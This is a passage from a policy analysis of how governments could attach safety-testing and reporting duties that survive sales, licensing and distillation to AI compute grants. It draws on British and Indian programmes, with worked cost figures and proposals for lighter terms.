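A parent guarantee addresses the case where a group lets a weak subsidiary, such as A Compute, sign for everyone. In England, a guarantee has been unenforceable since 1677 unless it is in writing and signed by the guarantor or someone the guarantor has authorised. British compute awards would need a new procedure to obtain this signature, because a recipient accepts the terms by logging in to the portal and using the machine, according to UKRI's *AI open access call* and *AIRR Innovator route*. An engineer's log-in can bind the company that won the award, but not its parent.

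Most start-ups have no parent company, and asking founders to risk their houses would drive away sensible people. Developer A could instead put $1 million into a trust account that pays an independent tester if the company stops testing. That would cover a year of tests and reports, and creditors should not be able to claim money properly held in trust for this purpose. The tester would also need a copy of M and a licence to run it, and Developer A should provide both at the start. However, $1 million is a lot of cash for a young company to leave untouched. A bank might issue a bond for the same sum for a yearly fee, but probably not to a company with no revenue.

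### Survival and expiry

> The Continuing Duties survive any transfer and end five years after the project ends, on the same day for every Covered Model and every holder. The State may not extend them.

Without the first sentence, a company might argue that its duties ended with the project. The second sentence gives a buyer an end date it can plan around. If each new derivative started its own five-year term, the duties might never end.

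Under the last sentence, the state would give up a power that British funders like to keep. Innovate UK reserves a "unilateral right to change" its terms at any time. The University of Bristol can change its access terms by posting a new version, which users accept by continuing to use the machine. That power is useful while someone is using the cluster, but if it also applied to a duty that lasts for years afterwards, a buyer could not rely on the duty's expiry date.

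If the duties expire, a developer can avoid them by holding back a risky version of M until the day after they end. A one-off duty, such as publishing the weights, should continue until the recipient performs it.

### The terms applied to Developer A

In the table, "bound" means that whoever controls the resulting model owes the state the tests and reports. The sales take place two years after the award, with three years of duties left.

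| Event | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A licensee fine-tunes M | Bound | The licensee signed before it received the weights |
| Developer A distils M | Bound | The definition covers every generation that its group trains |
| An outsider distils M through a website | Not bound | The outsider promised the state nothing |
| Developer A publishes M | Partly bound | Developer A tests first and reports what it learns, but downloaders owe the state nothing |
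| B buys Developer A's shares | Bound | The main shareholders may sell only after B signs |
| B buys M alone | Bound | Developer A may sell only after B signs |
| B takes a licence and hires the team | Partly bound | B signs for M, but a new model trained from random weights is not covered |
| Developer A becomes insolvent | Partly bound | The trust account pays for a year, but a court may sell M free of the duties |

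Wherever the table has "bound", the recipient signed a promise before receiving the model or the company. If Developer A or its shareholders break their own promise and complete a sale without B's signature, B owes the state no tests. The state would have a claim against the sellers and, if B knew about the terms, perhaps one against B for inducing the breach. The results for open release assume that the state has consented to publication and exempted it from the flow-down clause, since it isn't possible to collect a signature from every downloader under a public licence.

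No contract wording would change the result for the outsider. The state could require Developer A to watch for bulk collection of M's answers and close the accounts responsible, but Anthropic's experience with banned accounts suggests that a determined distiller would return under other names.

### Whether the terms would drive developers away

The main objection to these terms is that good developers will refuse the grant, investors will avoid companies that accepted it, and buyers will pay less for them. Developer A's figures partly support this objection. Tests and reports cost $1 million a year, or $5 million over five years, while the computing time would have cost $5.2 million on the market. The grant is therefore worth only $200,000 to the company after those costs. If investors hope to sell Developer A for $100 million and the terms lower the price by 1 per cent, or $1 million, the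 company would do better to rent its own chips.

A smaller grant covers less of the cost of the duties. At the same $2.50 an hour, a grant of 1 million GPU hours is worth $2.5 million, half the cost of the duties. A grant of 50,000 hours is worth $125,000, which would pay for about six weeks of the duties.

These sums overstate the burden for a company whose customers or regulators would require testing anyway. They also leave out what a buyer might gain from a tested model with good records. But a start-up choosing between a grant and a cloud company's free credits will probably do a similar calculation, and the cloud company is unlikely to require five years of incident reports.

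### IndiaAI's unsigned agreements

India offers the best evidence that contract terms can delay a compute programme, although the disputed terms there were mainly financial. Under the IndiaAI Mission, the government subsidises chips that private cloud companies rent out. The electronics ministry, MeitY, opened a call for Indian foundation models on 30 January 2025 in its press release *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). The call offered grants and compute credits in stages, with further money in exchange for shares.

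Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers* reported that the call for proposals left the shareholding details to later "mutual consent and agreement". The programme still received 506 proposals, according to IndiaAI's *Building India's Foundational AI Models*. Applying required little of applicants and did not commit them to terms that had not yet been set.

IndiaAI promised selected applicants formal funding or investment agreements in its *Information webinar on Call for Proposals for India's Foundation AI Models*. In May 2026, about a year after it picked the first companies, at least five of the twelve start-ups it had selected still had no signed agreement. The support combined a grant, debt and equity, with a cap on the state's shareholding. One executive would not start work until the terms were clear, although the state was to cover less than 20 per cent of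 the project's cost. In 2025 the founder of Soket, one of the first four companies, had said in Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* that the company had no proper letter confirming the cash part of its award.

Even the size of the subsidy was unclear. Inc42 relayed a report that foundation models would get all their computing free, while other work would get a 40 per cent discount. In February 2026, PIB, the government's press office, said the support for model developers covered up to 25 per cent of compute costs, through a mix of grants and equity.

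The award to Sarvam, the first company selected, can be checked. Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs* gave the subsidy as ₹98.68 crore (986.8 million rupees) for 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips over six months. That is about 17.9 million GPU hours. The lowest price in the ministry's list for a six-month rental of a fast H100 was ₹139 an hour, so the full bill would be about ₹2.49 billion, and

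986.8 million ÷ 2.49 billion ≈ 0.40.

The published subsidy therefore fits the 40 per cent rate and not a full subsidy, if Sarvam paid a price near the lowest bid.

The delays are good evidence against leaving terms open until after selection, but weaker evidence against strict terms, because these companies were waiting to learn what they would owe. The programme continued despite the delays. By August 2026 the government had chosen 20 model proposals and approved subsidised computing for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), though the chosen proposals may not all have led to signed agreements.

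Sarvam's later fundraising also counts against the claim that investors avoid companies with obligations to the state. The government gave Sarvam computing time in return for debentures that must convert into shares. The Free Press Journal reported that the state was expected to own 1 to 2 per cent of the company, which was valued at about $1.5 billion. Private investors had meanwhile put in $234 million. However, investors understand and can value a small shareholding, and a duty to test every later version of a model might worry them more.

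IndiaAI also gives the government a perpetual licence to use the model for public purposes, while the developer owns it, according to domain-b's *India gets into AI mode, plans to build own LLM*. The mission's head, Abhishek Singh, described this as "full autonomy to use it for public good" in Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*. The licence needs no action from a future owner and places little burden on the developer, but it is useful only if the government also holds a copy of the weights.

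A prominent founder asked why Sarvam's work was closed when taxpayers had subsidised it. A Sarvam co-founder answered that the state was getting shares in exchange for the computing time. Sarvam then said it would publish its models under permissive licences. The pledge thus came from public pressure, which a later owner might feel less strongly.

### What Britain's Sovereign AI asks for

By contrast, Britain's Sovereign AI, a £500 million government fund, asks for little beyond a chance to invest. It offers start-ups up to 1 million GPU hours on the AI Research Resource, the national computing network that includes Isambard-AI. In April 2026 it announced the first six recipients, including Cosine, which builds coding models for defence, and Odyssey, which also operates in California. According to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get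 first backing*, the fund agreed rights of first refusal on future investment with some of them, so that the public "captures value" from the computing time. *Sovereign AI Fund*, a briefing by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, counted five such deals.

Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, another law firm's briefing, explains that the fund can use the right when a company raises its next funding round. If an outside investor offers to put in £10 million, the fund can take up the investment on the same terms. The right has no obvious effect on a buyer that purchases existing shares or the model alone, since neither purchase is a new round. If the fund invests, it can negotiate a shareholder's veto over a later sale, but it won't get that chance if the company never raises another round.

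The University of Bristol's published access terms for Isambard-AI forbid commercial use. Users must make results freely available and may not do the research for "private or commercial consumption or gain". The project must come from a UKRI award unless the university agrees otherwise in writing. Six companies that hope to sell their models could hardly comply with all of these terms, so they presumably have separate written ones.

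Those published terms would not solve the successor problem either, because they have no rule for the sale of a model, a new owner or a derivative. The university claims no intellectual property in what users produce. It can suspend a user who breaks the rules, but suspension has no effect once the user has finished. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, an extract from the grant that paid for the machine, does include duties to report changes of ownership and to supply information on outcomes for up to seven years. Both duties fall on the university, which is unlikely to change ownership.

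Sovereign AI's conditions are brief. Its *Offer Beyond Investment* mentions due diligence before an award and compliance with all applicable laws, including copyright. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the fund would support companies that train on copyrighted work abroad without a licence. The minister replied that recipients of computing time must obey copyright law "while undertaking that funded activity", according to Hansard's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026). That duty covers the work on the cluster, not the resulting model. The "fundamental condition" in an example grant letter from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also applies to the funded activities, which must stay non-economic.

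The fund received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU hours in three months, or roughly 330,000 hours each, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). The state could lose half of these applicants and still have too many, but if it asked for much more in return, the best ones might leave first because they can most easily raise money elsewhere. India's 506 proposals also suggest that the number of applicants is a poor guide to who will sign.

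The fund does not require the companies it invests in to remain in Britain. Travers Smith calls this approach "incentives, not mandates" and thinks it is probably right. Sovereign AI's *Investment beyond the cash* (2026) lists fast visas, government contracts and a planned £250 million of cloud credits. The state could also use these incentives to protect obligations, by making each new benefit depend on an up-to-date record of tests and reports. This would work less well on a foreign buyer that wants only the model.

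### Ways to make the terms lighter

The easiest concession for the state is to ask for less. The full set of terms makes no sense for a 50,000-hour award, so the state could apply it only above, say, 1 million hours and ask smaller recipients for a final report and a licence to use the model. Some duties can also take effect only if a particular event occurs. The *Basic Research Grant Agreement* from ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research, includes commercial duties that apply only if someone exploits the results commercially, which the parties don't expect. A compute grant could treat safety tests the same way. Suppose Developer A tests M before its first release and then only when the added training passes 15 per cent, which happens once in five years. Two rounds of tests at $800,000 each and five years of reports at $200,000 a year cost $2.6 million, about half the original total.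 The company's net benefit from the grant rises from $200,000 to $2.6 million. In exchange, the state accepts that nobody will test changes below the 15 per cent threshold.

Earlier expiry dates help buyers more than they help the recipient, because the last years of a five-year term are most likely to fall after a sale. Cutting the reporting period to three years would save only $400,000, but B, buying in year two, would take on one year of reports instead of three. A date that suits an ordinary model may be too early for a dangerous one, since copies keep working after the developer has moved on. The state could choose the term after the first tests, with three years as the default and five if the results are worrying. The agreement would state both dates from the start, so a buyer would know the worst case.

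Scaling the duties to the state's share of training compute is a fair idea with an awkward limit. The length of a duty could be

T = 5 years × state-funded compute ÷ total compute.

The state paid for all of M's training, so M's duties last the full five years. If a company continues M's training with another 1.2×10²⁴ operations of its own, the state's share is 3 ÷ 4.2, or 71 per cent, and the duties last about three and a half years. The expanded model added 6×10²⁴ operations, so the state's share is a third and the duties last 20 months. For a distilled model, the formula has to count the teacher's training as well. D's developer paid for all of D's own training, so the state's share would otherwise be zero, although D learned nearly everything from M.

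Obligations of money and time can shrink with the state's share, but the content of a safety test should not, because a partial test is no use and a model is no less dangerous when a private investor paid for most of it. The formula also rewards companies for adding compute, but it reduces their obligations gradually, whereas a fixed threshold lets them escape all at once.

A simpler version would fix the share once, at the time of the award. British officials already collect the figures, because UKRI limits how much of a company's project cost the free computing can cover. For industrial research the limit is 70 per cent for a small company and 50 per cent for a large one, and for work closer to a product the limits are 45 and 25 per cent. On a five-year scale, a small company doing industrial research would owe at most three and a half years, and a large one building a product at most 15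 months. A start-up in the Indian executive's position, with less than 20 per cent of its costs covered, would owe less than a year. That seems about right for reporting duties but may be too short for a model with serious risks, for which the state should either pay a larger share or legislate.

The last concession is an agreed buyout, which lets the recipient end some duties early by paying a fixed price. English courts can refuse to enforce a sum payable for breach if it is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. That rule does not normally apply to a buyout price, because the company is choosing an option the agreement allows. Suppose the price is the grant's full market value of $5.2 million. With three years left, Developer A's duties cost it $3 million, so it has no reason to pay. If a foreign licence offer raises the cost of staying bound to $4.5 million, Developer A still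 keeps its promises. It pays only if leaving is worth more than $5.2 million, and then it does so openly instead of restructuring to avoid the duties.

The state has to decide beforehand which duties it would give up for money. If a buyer wanted to keep M closed, the state could use $5.2 million to train another open model, although the public would have to wait for it. The same sum would pay for plenty of tests, but the state couldn't run them without a copy of the current model, and it wouldn't see the incident reports. The buyout should therefore exclude safety duties and any limit on foreign transfers that exists for security reasons.
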